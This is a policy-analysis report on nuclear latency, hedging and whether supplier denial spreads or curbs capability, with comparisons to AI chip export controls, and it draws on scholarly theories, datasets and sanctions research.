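# Latent capability and hedging by states excluded from technology regimes

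## What it means to hold a capability in reserve

Latent capability, or latency, is the technical ability to make a restricted technology fairly quickly, whatever the owner intends to do with that ability. The term comes from the study of nuclear weapons, where scholars needed a word for countries that could build a bomb but had not. Similar questions now arise over advanced AI, since the United States restricts exports of the best AI chips and some researchers propose withholding such inputs from any country that stays outside an agreement. In both fields, some people think excluding states slows the spread of the capability, while others think it pushes those states to build their own, so that more of them end up able to manage alone than if they had been allowed to buy.

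Japan has had the technology to reprocess spent reactor fuel, which yields plutonium, since the 1970s, but it has no nuclear weapons. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) think that it could probably develop them within months, and they find little public evidence of an active plan to do so. A state is in a partly similar position if it owns a large cluster of AI accelerators (chips specialized for training and running AI models) but has never trained a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its day. It too has bought a costly ingredient without making the product. However, the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is set by physics, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, estimates that eight kilograms is enough for a first one, whereas the computing power behind a frontier model keeps growing.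 A cluster can also switch from answering customers' questions one week to training a new model the next.

### Latency, hedging, the threshold and breakout time

The nuclear literature uses its terms loosely, especially "latency". Levite and Dalton use it only for capability that a state accumulates unintentionally, through a civil nuclear program or other military work. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, uses it more broadly for how quickly a state could develop a weapon from its present level of technology if it chose to. The rest of this report uses the broader sense because a reprocessing plant looks much the same whatever its owner intends, and it is useful to count the plant without first settling that question.

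A hedging state deliberately builds or maintains latent capability to keep the option open. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite used the idea to help explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that people feared in the 1960s never appeared. In his account, many governments had reversed course, held back or hedged. He credited this mainly to the political climate that the United States had created.

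A threshold state has stopped close to a weapon. Levite and Dalton put the remaining distance at roughly three to six months from a decision to a first explosive device. Besides having the material, the state must be working on the warhead, a means of delivery, military procedures for handling the weapon, and a policy for holding back while drawing political benefit from its position. Once it has made the cores and components, it has passed the threshold, even if it keeps them in separate buildings. India and Pakistan were in that position in the 1990s, hours or days from an assembled bomb. Levite and Dalton also require an intention to reach the threshold, which makes Japan hard to classify because it could build a weapon quickly but its motives fit a state that is merely latent.

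Breakout time is the time a state would need to build a nuclear weapon once it decides to. Analysts usually calculate something narrower, the time to produce one "significant quantity" of weapon material, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. This is understandable, since material is easier to observe than warhead design, but the estimate can be badly misleading because it leaves out everything that happens after the material exists. It also depends on how the state proceeds, since one that works in secret will probably take longer than one that expels the inspectors and hurries.

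Older estimates of how long a state would need to build a bomb show how wide the uncertainty is. In 1977 Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated one year for nine non-weapon states that already had access to weapon material, four years for fifteen that had a reactor but no separated material, and at least six for the rest. In 2006 Robert Harney and colleagues broke a first uranium bomb project into 196 tasks and concluded that even a state with a prototype enrichment plant would need about four years. Sagan, who reviews both studies, objects that they used American practice as their model. A poorer state might be less competent than the American laboratories, and a hurried one might skip months of their testing. He thinks any general measure of latency is "likely to be a chimera". That seems right for a single number covering all countries, but an estimate for one country under stated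 conditions can still be useful.

### The treaty's bargain and the space beneath it

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is central to most of the nuclear record. Its text, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, asks all parties to facilitate the exchange of equipment and knowledge, and commits them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The disarmament commitment is the weakest part of the bargain. *Understanding the Text of the Treaty*, a tutorial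 from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), calls the preamble's commitment to disarmament vague and notes the lack of a clear timeline.

Under safeguards, each non-weapon state accepts IAEA inspection and accounting of all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, so that the agency can verify that none of it goes into weapons. The treaty also bars suppliers from providing a non-weapon state with such material, or with equipment specially designed to process it, unless the material comes under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting governments set up after India's 1974 nuclear test, adds further export controls. It is an informal body with no treaty of its own, and its members apply common guidelines through their own export laws. These guidelines include particular restraint over enrichment and reprocessing.

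Enrichment and reprocessing get special treatment because the same equipment can supply both reactors and weapons. They are steps in the fuel cycle, the industrial chain that makes and recycles reactor fuel. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. A power reactor typically needs a few percent and a bomb around ninety, and centrifuges that can reach the first level can reach the second if they are rearranged and given more time. Reprocessing dissolves spent fuel and separates out the plutonium, which can go back into a reactor or into a warhead. Sagan stresses that no state can build its own bomb without one of these two processes, even if it has many physicists. Both also take years to master. A 2005 study by Zentner, Coles and Talbott for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which Sagan draws on, found that successful national programs took an average of fourteen years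 to reach significant production with centrifuges and ten with reprocessing.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons from making them, but leaves the hardest part of making one lawful. Levite and Dalton call the result a gray area. The treaty doesn't define "manufacture or otherwise acquire". IAEA safeguards check whether a state's declarations about nuclear material are correct and complete, and the agency has no routine mandate to investigate warhead design or missiles. A state may enrich uranium beyond 20 percent, turn it into metal and cast the metal. These steps have few peaceful uses, but no agreed prohibition covers the steps themselves. A state may also leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

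The treaty's gray area was deliberate. Levite and Dalton argue that many governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep some way back to it in an emergency, and that the negotiators understood this. The gray area helped bring those governments in. It also means that two kinds of refusal operate at once. The treaty's rule on weapons is exclusion, a standing bar on every state outside the group of five. A supplier's refusal to sell a reprocessing plant is denial, which can affect even a country that has kept all its promises. That country's government has some reason to feel that it is getting less from the second half of the bargain.

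### What suppliers of AI can refuse

No treaty draws a comparable line for AI, and controls so far mostly deny states access to inputs. Four inputs matter. Accelerators are the most obvious, because they are physical, expensive and countable. Chip-making tools are one step further back, and a state that masters them can make its own accelerators instead of relying on those it has bought. The third input is finished models, which are usually accessed through an online service that the provider can switch off. Foreign governments had to respond to such a cutoff in June 2026. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone who has downloaded the trained parameters can keep running them. The fourth input is people, who carry know-how across borders and are harder to control through export law than goods.

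The comparison with nuclear controls fits accelerators best. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI, several of which treat the chip supply chain as the counterpart of weapon material. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which closely follows the nuclear bargain, members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to nonmembers. Hatz notes the standard complaint about such schemes, that a club of advanced states may entrench a global hierarchy, as critics say the nuclear regime did.

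She also lists ways the analogy fails. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, its development is hard to detect, and private firms do much of the work. The first difference probably matters most for a hedging state. A country refused enriched uranium can still generate electricity by other means, but refusing it AI accelerators affects hospitals, banks and universities as well as any military program. Its government therefore has ordinary commercial reasons to look for a substitute, which makes it harder to tell a hedge from an industrial policy.

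The rough AI counterpart of breakout time is the time a follower would need to catch a leader that has stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreed pause between two powers, with the follower six months behind. If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs twelve months to catch up rather than six, because much of its early progress comes from the leader's ideas and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. But both sides keep installing chips during the pause. With computing power doubling every six months, the catch-up time falls to 5.74 months by the end of the second year, even though the gap in capability has not changed. These figures rest on assumptions for an illustrative scenario and do not estimate any real country's position. They do show how an AI hedger may shorten its catch-up time just by buying hardware that the agreement allows. This has no close nuclear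 parallel, since a nuclear hedger shortens its breakout time by adding centrifuges or material that inspectors can measure against a fixed quantity.

### The backfire claim, taken apart

The backfire claim is that exclusion leaves more states with independent capability than access would have. A version of it has circulated in nuclear scholarship for years. Jacques Hymans, whom Sagan quotes, argued that continually raising the hurdles to civil nuclear development would cause resentment and weaken the nonproliferation regime. Sagan replies that such arguments rely on inflated counts of capable states. Hymans used a 1992 count of 48, which was based on the assumption that every country could get uranium. In a related index by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, Trinidad and Tobago ranked above North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

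Sagan has the better of that exchange on measurement, but Hymans was also making a point about motive, which a better index does not answer. He conceded that determined leaders would get their materials "more slowly and with difficulty". A control can therefore stiffen a government's resolve and still slow it down. To keep such effects apart, it helps to split the backfire claim into four:

1. Denial raises the effort a state puts into making the technology itself.
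2. Denial raises the capability the state reaches.
3. The total spread of capability, across all states, ends higher than it would have under access.
4. The latency that results is dangerous.

Each of these compares what happened with what would have happened if suppliers had agreed, which nobody can observe and which is hard to estimate. Effort, for example, is hard to attribute to a refusal because suppliers tend to refuse the states they already suspect, and those states often have a threatening neighbor or a weapons lobby at home. If spending rises after a refusal, the refusal may have caused the increase, or the neighbor may have caused both.

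A state that spends more on a technology after being refused access does not necessarily become more capable. If it doubles its budget but each unit of money buys a third as much, it ends up with two-thirds of what it would have had. Access also affects what a state can do alone. Every state that has built nuclear weapons had some help from abroad, according to work by Itty Abraham that Sagan cites, so a state can learn from a friendly supplier. But a state that rents everything may learn little and lose it all when the contract ends. The right comparison is therefore between what the state can do alone after a refusal and what it could do alone after a period of access.

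Measuring how denial affects the total spread of a capability requires counting every state it affected. Suppose suppliers refuse ten countries, and two build their own plants while eight give up. Whether the policy backfired depends on how many of the ten would have had independent plants under open sale. It backfired if only one would have, but it worked if five would have, despite the two conspicuous failures.

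A state can hold a latent capability for decades without incident. According to Levite and Dalton, most states that approached the nuclear threshold stopped short or turned back. But approaching it can provoke sanctions, sabotage or attack, as it did for Iran, which Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 and again from February 2026. Without enrichment plants, Iran would still have had the same enemies, and one can reasonably doubt that it would have lived in peace.

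The history of technology denial is prone to a selection effect, a bias that comes from studying atypical cases, because a state that builds a technology after being refused it becomes famous, while one that drops the idea leaves few records. Zentner, Coles and Talbott guarded against this by including programs that failed. They counted eighteen countries with an interest in centrifuge enrichment, of which seven produced more than gram quantities of material. Someone who studied only those seven would conclude that determined states always succeed.

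Studies can also overestimate how well denial works if they count countries that never wanted the bomb, because suppliers' refusals don't explain why those countries didn't build one. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence estimates, and many later academic studies, report a desire for weapons behind programs where there was little or none.

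## Theory: why a state would stop short, and when denial would push it there

Levite argues that many governments ran nuclear programs without wanting a bomb. Levite and Dalton reviewed the historical cases and identified seven reasons for a state to approach the threshold and stay there.

Four of these concern people at home and allies. Staying at the threshold gives a leader the flexibility to satisfy both hawks and doves and put off the decision. Taiwanese officials in the 1970s and 1980s said quite explicitly that they wanted this status. It also has some legitimacy, because the law leaves it open. Even the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, permits peaceful explosions with devices similar to those in weapons. Threshold status reassures hawks that the option survives and allies that the state has not used it. Finally, it gives the state leverage,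 which Levite and Dalton think may matter most, because others will offer it benefits to go no further. Sweden's weapons research in the 1950s brought it civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit American promise of protection.

The rest concern adversaries. Levite and Dalton use "dissuasion" to mean a threat to cross the threshold if an enemy keeps up its pressure or attacks the nuclear program. They reserve "deterrence" for threats aimed at an enemy's own nuclear plans, such as the Saudi promise to match an Iranian bomb. In "offensive sanctuarization," a state harasses its neighbors with low-level violence and relies on being close to a bomb to discourage reprisals. Levite and Dalton see this in Iran's conduct.

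A list of seven reasons can fit almost any program, especially since they accept that leaders may have several reasons at once and change them over time. More importantly, none of the seven is a reaction to being refused technology. The list covers supply only under leverage. Sweden's reward included nuclear cooperation, so a state might hedge partly to get suppliers to sell, and a refusal would give it one more thing to bargain for.

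Staying at the threshold is also expensive because facilities decay and experts retire, although weapon material keeps well. Levite and Dalton offer three reasons why most governments turned back, but admit that nobody can prove them. Some governments accepted a protector's guarantee, some decided the risks outweighed the gains, and some feared that a program with enough people and money behind it would become politically impossible to stop.

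### What moves a hedger

Vipin Narang, a political scientist, has tried to predict which states hedge and how. His *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) treated hedging as one strategy alongside three ways of actively pursuing a weapon. His book *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) divides hedgers into technical, insurance and hard types. Shaw's review of the book, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (2022), sets out the questions used to tell these types apart.

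Narang first asks whether the state faces an acute threat. If it doesn't, he expects technical hedging, in which the state develops relevant technology without talking about weapons. Argentina and Brazil are his examples. If it does face an acute threat but a great power has formally promised to defend it, he expects insurance hedging, in which the state shortens the time it would need to build a bomb and lets its protector know what would make it build one. Japan has done this for decades. Whenever its surroundings grow more dangerous, Japanese leaders mention the nuclear option, and the United States reaffirms its nuclear guarantee.

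A threatened state with no such promise becomes a hard hedger if its politicians disagree about building the bomb. Once they agree, it pursues a weapon openly if it is too strong for others to stop, under a great power's protection if that power finds the state useful, and otherwise in secret. A technical hedger can therefore change type when an enemy appears, and an insurance hedger when it loses its protector, while a hard hedger's choice depends mainly on domestic politics.

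Narang's sorting questions do not include denial. He accepts that nothing stops a determined state forever, and recommends delaying programs to buy time for political change while working to divide the domestic consensus behind them. But a refusal that offends every party in parliament could help to create that consensus. Suppliers should worry about this most with a hard hedger, which lacks only that consensus. With a technical hedger, which has no pressing enemy, the same refusal might cause little more than a diplomatic quarrel.

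Shaw's main objection to the scheme is that Narang studied only states that had explored getting the bomb. Narang's theory therefore doesn't explain the majority that never did, including some with large nuclear industries. This is a serious gap for the backfire claim, because such states might have been content to buy nuclear technology while they had access to it, and started building their own only once suppliers refused them.

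### How near the bomb is near enough

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, examines whether a state can deter attack without having built a bomb, and describes three ways it might try. In deterrence by proliferation, the state threatens only to acquire nuclear weapons, which would punish other governments because they dislike the spread of such weapons. In deterrence by delayed attack, it threatens to build a bomb after a war has begun and then use it. Deterrence by doubt relies on the enemy's fear that a bomb already exists. Before the ground war of 1991, the American commander Norman Schwarzkopf worried that Iraq might have a nuclear device. Iraq had started a crash program in August 1990, hoping to have a weapon by the following April. The coalition still attacked in February, so the case is better evidence that doubt can arise than that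 it deters.

The main weakness of all such threats is the delay before the state could build a bomb. An enemy may not think that far ahead, may expect to win or destroy the plants before a bomb exists, or may care less about distant harm. A state that carried out its threat would also have to pay for the weapons and probably endure sanctions. And the threat may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered a preventive strike on an adversary's nuclear plants.

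Fuhrmann's conditions for success follow from these problems. The state needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and others must know about it. Belgium and Argentina could have built a bomb at about the same time in the early 1980s, but only Argentina had an active program for making weapon material, and only Argentina made other governments nervous. The stakes must also be high. When Russian aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, for example, nobody would have believed that Japan would build nuclear weapons in response. Finally, a state that threatens to acquire weapons must show restraint, because a rival that expects it to build them anyway gains nothing by holding back.

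Tristan Volpe's *Atomic Leverage* (2017) examines a different use of the same capability, which is to extract concessions from the United States with the prospect of a bomb. The state must convince Washington both that it will go ahead if refused and that it will stop if it gets the concessions. Greater capability makes the threat more believable but the promise less so. In an interview with the NPS Foundation, Volpe described leverage as an upside-down U, highest at intermediate levels of capability. His studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea consistently placed this "sweet spot" around the ability to produce weapon material. A state well short of that point can't make a believable threat, while one far beyond it would have to give up so much to prove its restraint that the bargain might no longer be worthwhile.

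Fuhrmann and Volpe disagree about what happens as a state gets closer to being able to build a nuclear weapon. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, argues that being technically closer helps a state, provided that others believe it is not determined to arm. He thinks it can persuade them by keeping its treaty commitments and avoiding work on explosives or test sites. Volpe agrees that others can learn from such steps, but thinks the steps become too burdensome or too weak once a state can produce the nuclear material and make a weapon from it.

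Some of this disagreement arises because they ask different questions. The state in Volpe's theory wants something new, such as more aid, while the state in Fuhrmann's mostly wants to be left alone. A government paying for restraint has reason to demand better proof than one deciding whether to attack. But the two also disagree about how quickly trust declines as capability grows, and Iran was the hard case. Two months before the strikes of June 2025, Fuhrmann judged that Iran had the technology for latent deterrence but lacked the reputation for restraint. Others, including the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz, doubt the whole idea. Waltz thought that a capacity to build bombs would invite instability. Fuhrmann reports statistical support for his version, but Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark concluded from their own analysis that latency by itself provides few security benefits.

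In both Fuhrmann's and Volpe's accounts, the plant that matters most is one that suppliers are especially reluctant to sell. A state that never gets the plant gains little leverage or protection, but if it builds one despite the suppliers' refusal, the refusal may have strengthened its hedge. Fuhrmann argues that an expensive program is better evidence of resolve than a speech, and a refusal raises the expense. He also points out that once a country can make such plants by itself, outsiders find it harder to rule out hidden ones, and its engineers can rebuild what an enemy bombs. Outsiders would usually learn more from a plant bought abroad and run under safeguards.

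### What a refusal changes

Denial can encourage hedging most directly by making governments fear for their supply. A government that runs its reactors on imported fuel, and sees a supplier cut off another country, may want its own enrichment plant even if the fuel it produces costs more, so one refusal can alarm several states. A refusal can also hurt a government's pride, particularly when a neighbor gets better terms. The United States consented to Japan's enrichment and reprocessing in 1988 and, as Levite and Dalton note, has not given South Korea the same permission.

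Denial may also protect a home industry. An import ban sends customers to local producers, who earn money and gain practice even if their product is worse. Levite and Dalton's seven reasons don't include this mechanism, probably because an enrichment plant has few customers. The effect should be much stronger for a product that thousands of firms want. The nuclear record offers clearer evidence of lobbies that benefit from denial. Atomic agencies, engineers and navies get funding when a state pursues self-reliance, and a foreign refusal to supply technology strengthens their case. Levite and Dalton warn that technical staff may push a program further than officials have authorized.

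However, denial makes the work slower and more expensive. Even successful centrifuge programs have typically needed more than a decade, and Fuhrmann reports that Iran took twenty-one years to reach a large plant. In that time a government can fall or a threat can pass, which is why Narang puts so much weight on delay.

Fear of punishment can stop a state much sooner. When South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s, the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, wanted Seoul to understand that "far more than our nuclear support is at stake", meaning the whole security relationship. But a threat like this depends on the state having something to lose. A supplier can't threaten to cut links it has already cut, so complete exclusion may leave it with less influence than partial access.

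Denial also cuts a state off from foreign teachers. The United States helped Iran's nuclear program from the 1950s until the revolution of 1979, although officials in Washington recognized the long-term risk. Fuhrmann argues that suppliers provide such help because they benefit from a sale immediately, while the harm comes later. Analysts should therefore ask how much of a state's independent capability came from earlier access before attributing it to a refusal.

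### Simple machines and difficult organizations

How much a refusal to supply a technology slows a state down depends on how hard the technology is to build. R. Scott Kemp, a specialist in nuclear technology, argues that many states could build simple centrifuges without foreign help. These centrifuges would be less efficient than modern ones, but a state that wants material for a few bombs doesn't need to compete on price. If he is right, controls on advanced parts do little to stop such states and mostly irritate them.

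Others have moved some way towards this view. Levite and Dalton say that the spread of centrifuge technology has greatly lowered the technical and economic barriers, and that enrichment plants are easier to hide than governments once thought. Christopher Ford, formerly the US assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, goes further in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024). He now considers prevention primarily a political problem of influencing decisions, though he would keep restricting the tools.

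The reply associated with Jacques Hymans is that organization and management are the real limits. Specialists must work together for years, report their failures honestly and avoid promising what they can't deliver. Iraqi scientists, according to Levite and Dalton, promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically feasible, which better imported parts would not have prevented.

Most of the countries that pursued centrifuges failed, which gives Hymans some support. This does not refute Kemp, because some of the failed programs may have been half-hearted or aimed at more ambitious machines. The two claims are also compatible, since Kemp's is about what a competent team could do and Hymans's is about how many governments can assemble such a team and let it work without interference.

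Kemp and Hymans both imply that a refusal affects success less than suppliers hope, because a well-run program succeeds without help and a badly run one may fail even with it. They differ over states that start a program because someone refused them. If Kemp is right, many of these states should succeed. If Hymans is right, they will do no better than their institutions allow, however angry they are.

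### A worked example with invented numbers

A small model of twenty imaginary states, in which all the numbers are made up, shows how the effects combine. With access to foreign supply, 10 percent of the states seek an independent capability. Under denial, 30 percent do, but fewer of their attempts succeed.

| Policy | States that try | Share that succeed | Expected number with independent capability |
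|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Access | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Denial with a moderate effect on success | 6 | 30% | 1.8 |
| Denial with a strong effect on success | 6 | 15% | 0.9 |

Denial backfires in the middle row and works in the bottom one, although the number of attempts is the same. Because attempts have tripled, denial reduces the spread only if the success rate falls below about 27 percent, a third of its former level. Neither figure alone shows whether denial worked, because in both rows attempts rise and the success rate falls.

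The 30 percent in the middle row also averages two states that would have tried anyway with four that try only because of the refusal. If the first two now succeed half the time, they contribute 1.0 to the total, and the other four must succeed 20 percent of the time to bring it to 1.8. If those four are as badly organized as Hymans might expect and all fail, the total stays at 1.0, below the 1.6 under access. The answer therefore depends heavily on the states that the refusal provoked, which are hard to identify in any real history.

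The apparent effect of denial also depends on when it is measured. If programs take ten years with foreign help and fifteen without it, denial looks like a complete success in year twelve but may look like a mistake by year sixteen. A supplier that wanted only to get through a dangerous decade might reasonably accept the later result.

Chance is a further difficulty, because the totals are averages over many imagined histories and only one history occurs. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, a single history under the middle row's version of denial would produce more capable states than a single history under access only about 38 percent of the time. It would produce fewer about 31 percent of the time and the same number otherwise. Even a perfect count of capable states could therefore mislead about which policy produces more of them on average.

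The model also treats every capable state alike, which few governments do. Ford says that nobody needs to worry much about Germany's part in the enrichment consortium URENCO. He even suggests that a Japan with latent capability may be preferable both to one without it and to one with bombs, since it might make China more cautious. On that view, one state could gain the capability harmlessly, while stopping another from gaining it could justify a great deal of effort.

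### Evidence that would separate the mechanisms

The first thing to check is whether the state began building before anyone refused it. If it did, the refusal can't have started the program, though it may have enlarged it. The next thing to check is the state's behavior, which should differ depending on the mechanism.

| Mechanism | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Insecure supply | The state stockpiles and looks for second suppliers, and may give up its own plant for supply it trusts. |
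| Status grievance | Offers of fuel change little. The state wants the rights a rival has, and a small plant may satisfy it. |
| Protected home market | Firms invest their own money and lobby against imports when suppliers relent. |
| Domestic lobbies | The program survives changes of government and the end of the refusal. |
| Cost, delay and lost know-how | Work continues but stalls at the parts or skills that suppliers withheld. |
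| Fear of punishment | The state stops soon after a threat, even though the technical work was going well. |

If spending follows military crises or doubts about an ally, regardless of what suppliers do, that would suggest the motive is security and the suppliers' refusal is incidental. An apparent halt is also ambiguous, because a frightened government may hide its program instead of ending it.

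Bowen, Esfandiary and Moran (2016), in *The Nature of Nuclear Hedging*, propose looking at a suspected hedger's technical development, its national narrative about nuclear technology and its diplomacy together. The narrative is probably the least reliable of the three for judging the effects of denial, because a government that wants a bomb and one that wants only fuel can both complain about unreliable suppliers. A state's response to a serious offer of supply is better evidence, since the state gives something up whether it accepts or refuses. The most useful cases would be those in which a supplier changes its policy while the state's enemies, allies and government stay the same.

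## Cross-country statistics on latency, supply and sanctions

A case history can show that a government built a plant after suppliers refused to sell it one. Finding out whether refusals generally have that effect requires comparing many countries, including those where little happened. Political scientists have made such comparisons using regressions, which estimate how closely two things are related after accounting for other differences between countries. Their results depend a good deal on which countries they count as able to build a bomb.

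### Counting the capable states

Published counts of states with latent nuclear capability range from five to sixty-nine. Frank Barnaby treated any civil nuclear program as a sign of capability, which implies a count of around sixty-nine. Nelson and Sprecher counted only non-weapon states that could make nuclear fuel in large plants, which were Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. Stephen Meyer found thirty-four capable states in 1982, using ten indicators of industry and skill. He had no direct count of explosives and electronics experts, so he used as a substitute whether a country made cars, or assembled them and also made radios or televisions. Richard Stoll extended the series to 1992 and got forty-eight, the figure Hymans later relied on.

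Sagan objects that such indicators measure how self-sufficient a long weapons program could be, not how soon a state could build a bomb after deciding to. Jo and Gartzke's version of the index placed South Africa below Egypt in 2001, although South Africa had built six bombs in the 1980s and still held at least 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, while Egypt had two research reactors. Sagan also found that some of the popular estimates rested on a misquotation of Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA. ElBaradei said in 2004 that forty countries or more might have the know-how for a bomb, and that this would be worrying if they also had the material, but others repeated the number without the condition.

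Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a dataset in 2015 of enrichment and reprocessing plants on which construction began between 1939 and 2012. They searched the open record on all 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, and accepted a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. They found 241 plants in 31 countries. A deposited version, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, lists 253, so the exact total is uncertain.

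On the older indicators, the number of capable states rose by fourteen in a decade, although part of that rise came from Stoll's assumption that every country could buy uranium. The number of countries with a working plant, by contrast, has stayed roughly constant since the early 1970s. In 1987, the peak year for plants, only 22 countries were operating one. Supplier controls tightened from the mid-1970s onward, so by this measure there was no surge of new latent states to support the claim that the controls backfired. This doesn't prove that the controls worked, because fewer governments may have wanted such plants anyway.

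Ten of the 31 countries went on to build nuclear weapons. Several of the ten had decided on a bomb first and built the plants to get it, so the one-in-three rate does not measure how likely latency is to lead to the bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach classify 22 of the 31 as having built plants at least partly for military purposes and find that 21 built at least one in secret. In *Hedging Our Bets*, Whitlark and Mehta (2019) count 32 latent states. Over their whole histories, ten acquired weapons, another seventeen had a weapons program, and five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had one.

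The two classifications treat Japan differently. Fuhrmann and Tkach code its plants as civilian because no weapons program was under way when Japan built them. Whitlark and Mehta must count Japan among their seventeen, since it appears in neither of the other groups. The reason is presumably its wartime program. Both choices are defensible, but neither classification has a category for hedgers, the kind of state that matters most here.

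### Whether supply spreads weapons

If foreign help makes countries capable, withholding it should reduce the spread of latent capability. Of the 31 latent countries, 27 built at least one plant with help that a foreign government had approved, but only 70 of the 241 plants involved such help. Perhaps countries learn from an assisted plant and build later ones themselves, though the totals don't show the order in which plants were built. They also understate foreign help, because Fuhrmann and Tkach leave out sales by private firms that acted without their government's permission.

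Fuhrmann went further in his book *Atomic Assistance*, arguing that even peaceful aid, such as reactors and training, makes weapons programs more likely. Matthew Kroenig studied more dangerous aid, which gives countries the means to make weapon material, and found that recipients were more likely to acquire the bomb. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a similar conclusion about the IAEA's technical aid. If these findings are causal, access spreads capability and the backfire claim is harder to defend.

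The main difficulty is that countries choose whether to ask for help. A government that secretly wants a bomb has an extra reason to request a reactor, so aid and weapons programs would be correlated even if its engineers learned nothing useful from the reactor. Suppliers also choose whom to help, and may favor friends who are unlikely to seek weapons, which would make aid look safer than it is. Researchers can control for a country's wealth or rivalries in a regression, but they can't easily control for its government's hidden ambitions.

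Jo and Gartzke's work has a related problem. They found a strong association between latent capability and the start of a weapons program, and concluded that the spread of nuclear knowledge had outweighed the restraining effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But they measured that spread by the logarithm of the number of years since 1938, which grew at the same rate for every country, regardless of what its engineers were doing. Anything else that changed steadily over the period could have produced the same result, and Sagan reasonably denies that we can learn much about the treaty from it.

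Other scholars think that supplying civil nuclear technology can restrain proliferation. According to work by the political scientists Nicholas Miller and Rebecca Davis Gibbons, summarized in Herzog (2020), *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"*, civil nuclear energy programs seldom lead to the bomb and may even discourage it. They attract scrutiny and depend on foreign fuel, parts and services, which a government would put at risk by seeking weapons.

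This is compatible with Kroenig's finding because the two findings concern different goods. A power reactor that runs on imported fuel makes its owner more dependent on suppliers and brings it only part of the way to a bomb. A reprocessing plant brings its owner much closer and may also reduce its dependence. Refusing to sell reactors could therefore backfire even if refusing to sell reprocessing plants works, so any comparison of denial with access needs to specify the technology.

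### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

The visible record of American nonproliferation sanctions is poor. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), which reviews Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, Fuhrmann reports from the book that sanctions stopped an existing weapons program in only three of 22 cases, about 14 percent. They failed against South Africa between 1975 and 1982, against Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and against North Korea from 2002.

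Miller argues that this record hides most of what sanctions achieve, because leaders consider the likely punishment before they start a program. Those with a lot to lose never begin, so they are never sanctioned. The governments that go ahead are mostly those that expected sanctions and decided they could bear them. Suppose ten governments would start a program if there were no threat of sanctions, and the threat deters seven. If the other three continue despite being sanctioned, the success rate of imposed sanctions is zero, although the policy has prevented seven of the ten programs.

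The threat of sanctions can deter a state only if the threat is credible and the state depends on the country making it. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the American threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that committed the government to punish proliferators and the United States began to do so regularly. He measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops in the country. He tests the argument with a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He finds that since the late 1970s the threat has deterred dependent states from starting weapons programs, and that only insulated, inward-looking regimes have pursued them.

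The argument also implies that sanctions should work against a program already under way when the government has misjudged them. South Korea and Taiwan started their programs before the American laws existed and did not expect punishment. Iraq and, for a time, Iran gave way when sanctions did more damage than they had expected. (These are four countries, so the count of three successes evidently omits one.) Miller's dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, makes the point about misjudgment with studies of Taiwan and Pakistan, of which only Taiwan ended without a bomb.

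Miller's explanation of why the visible success rate is so low is persuasive. The number of programs the threat prevented is harder to estimate, because other things changed at almost the same time. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Saunders and colleagues, points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting the market in the mid-1970s. Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may pick up some of the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Miller finds a similar pattern when he accounts for treaty membership. Müller and Schmidt, whose figures Herzog reports, counted weapons activity in 24 of 58 economically capable states before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, and in only 13 of 83 afterwards. The treaty, the suppliers' restrictions and the American threat could each have contributed to this fall from 41 to 16 percent.

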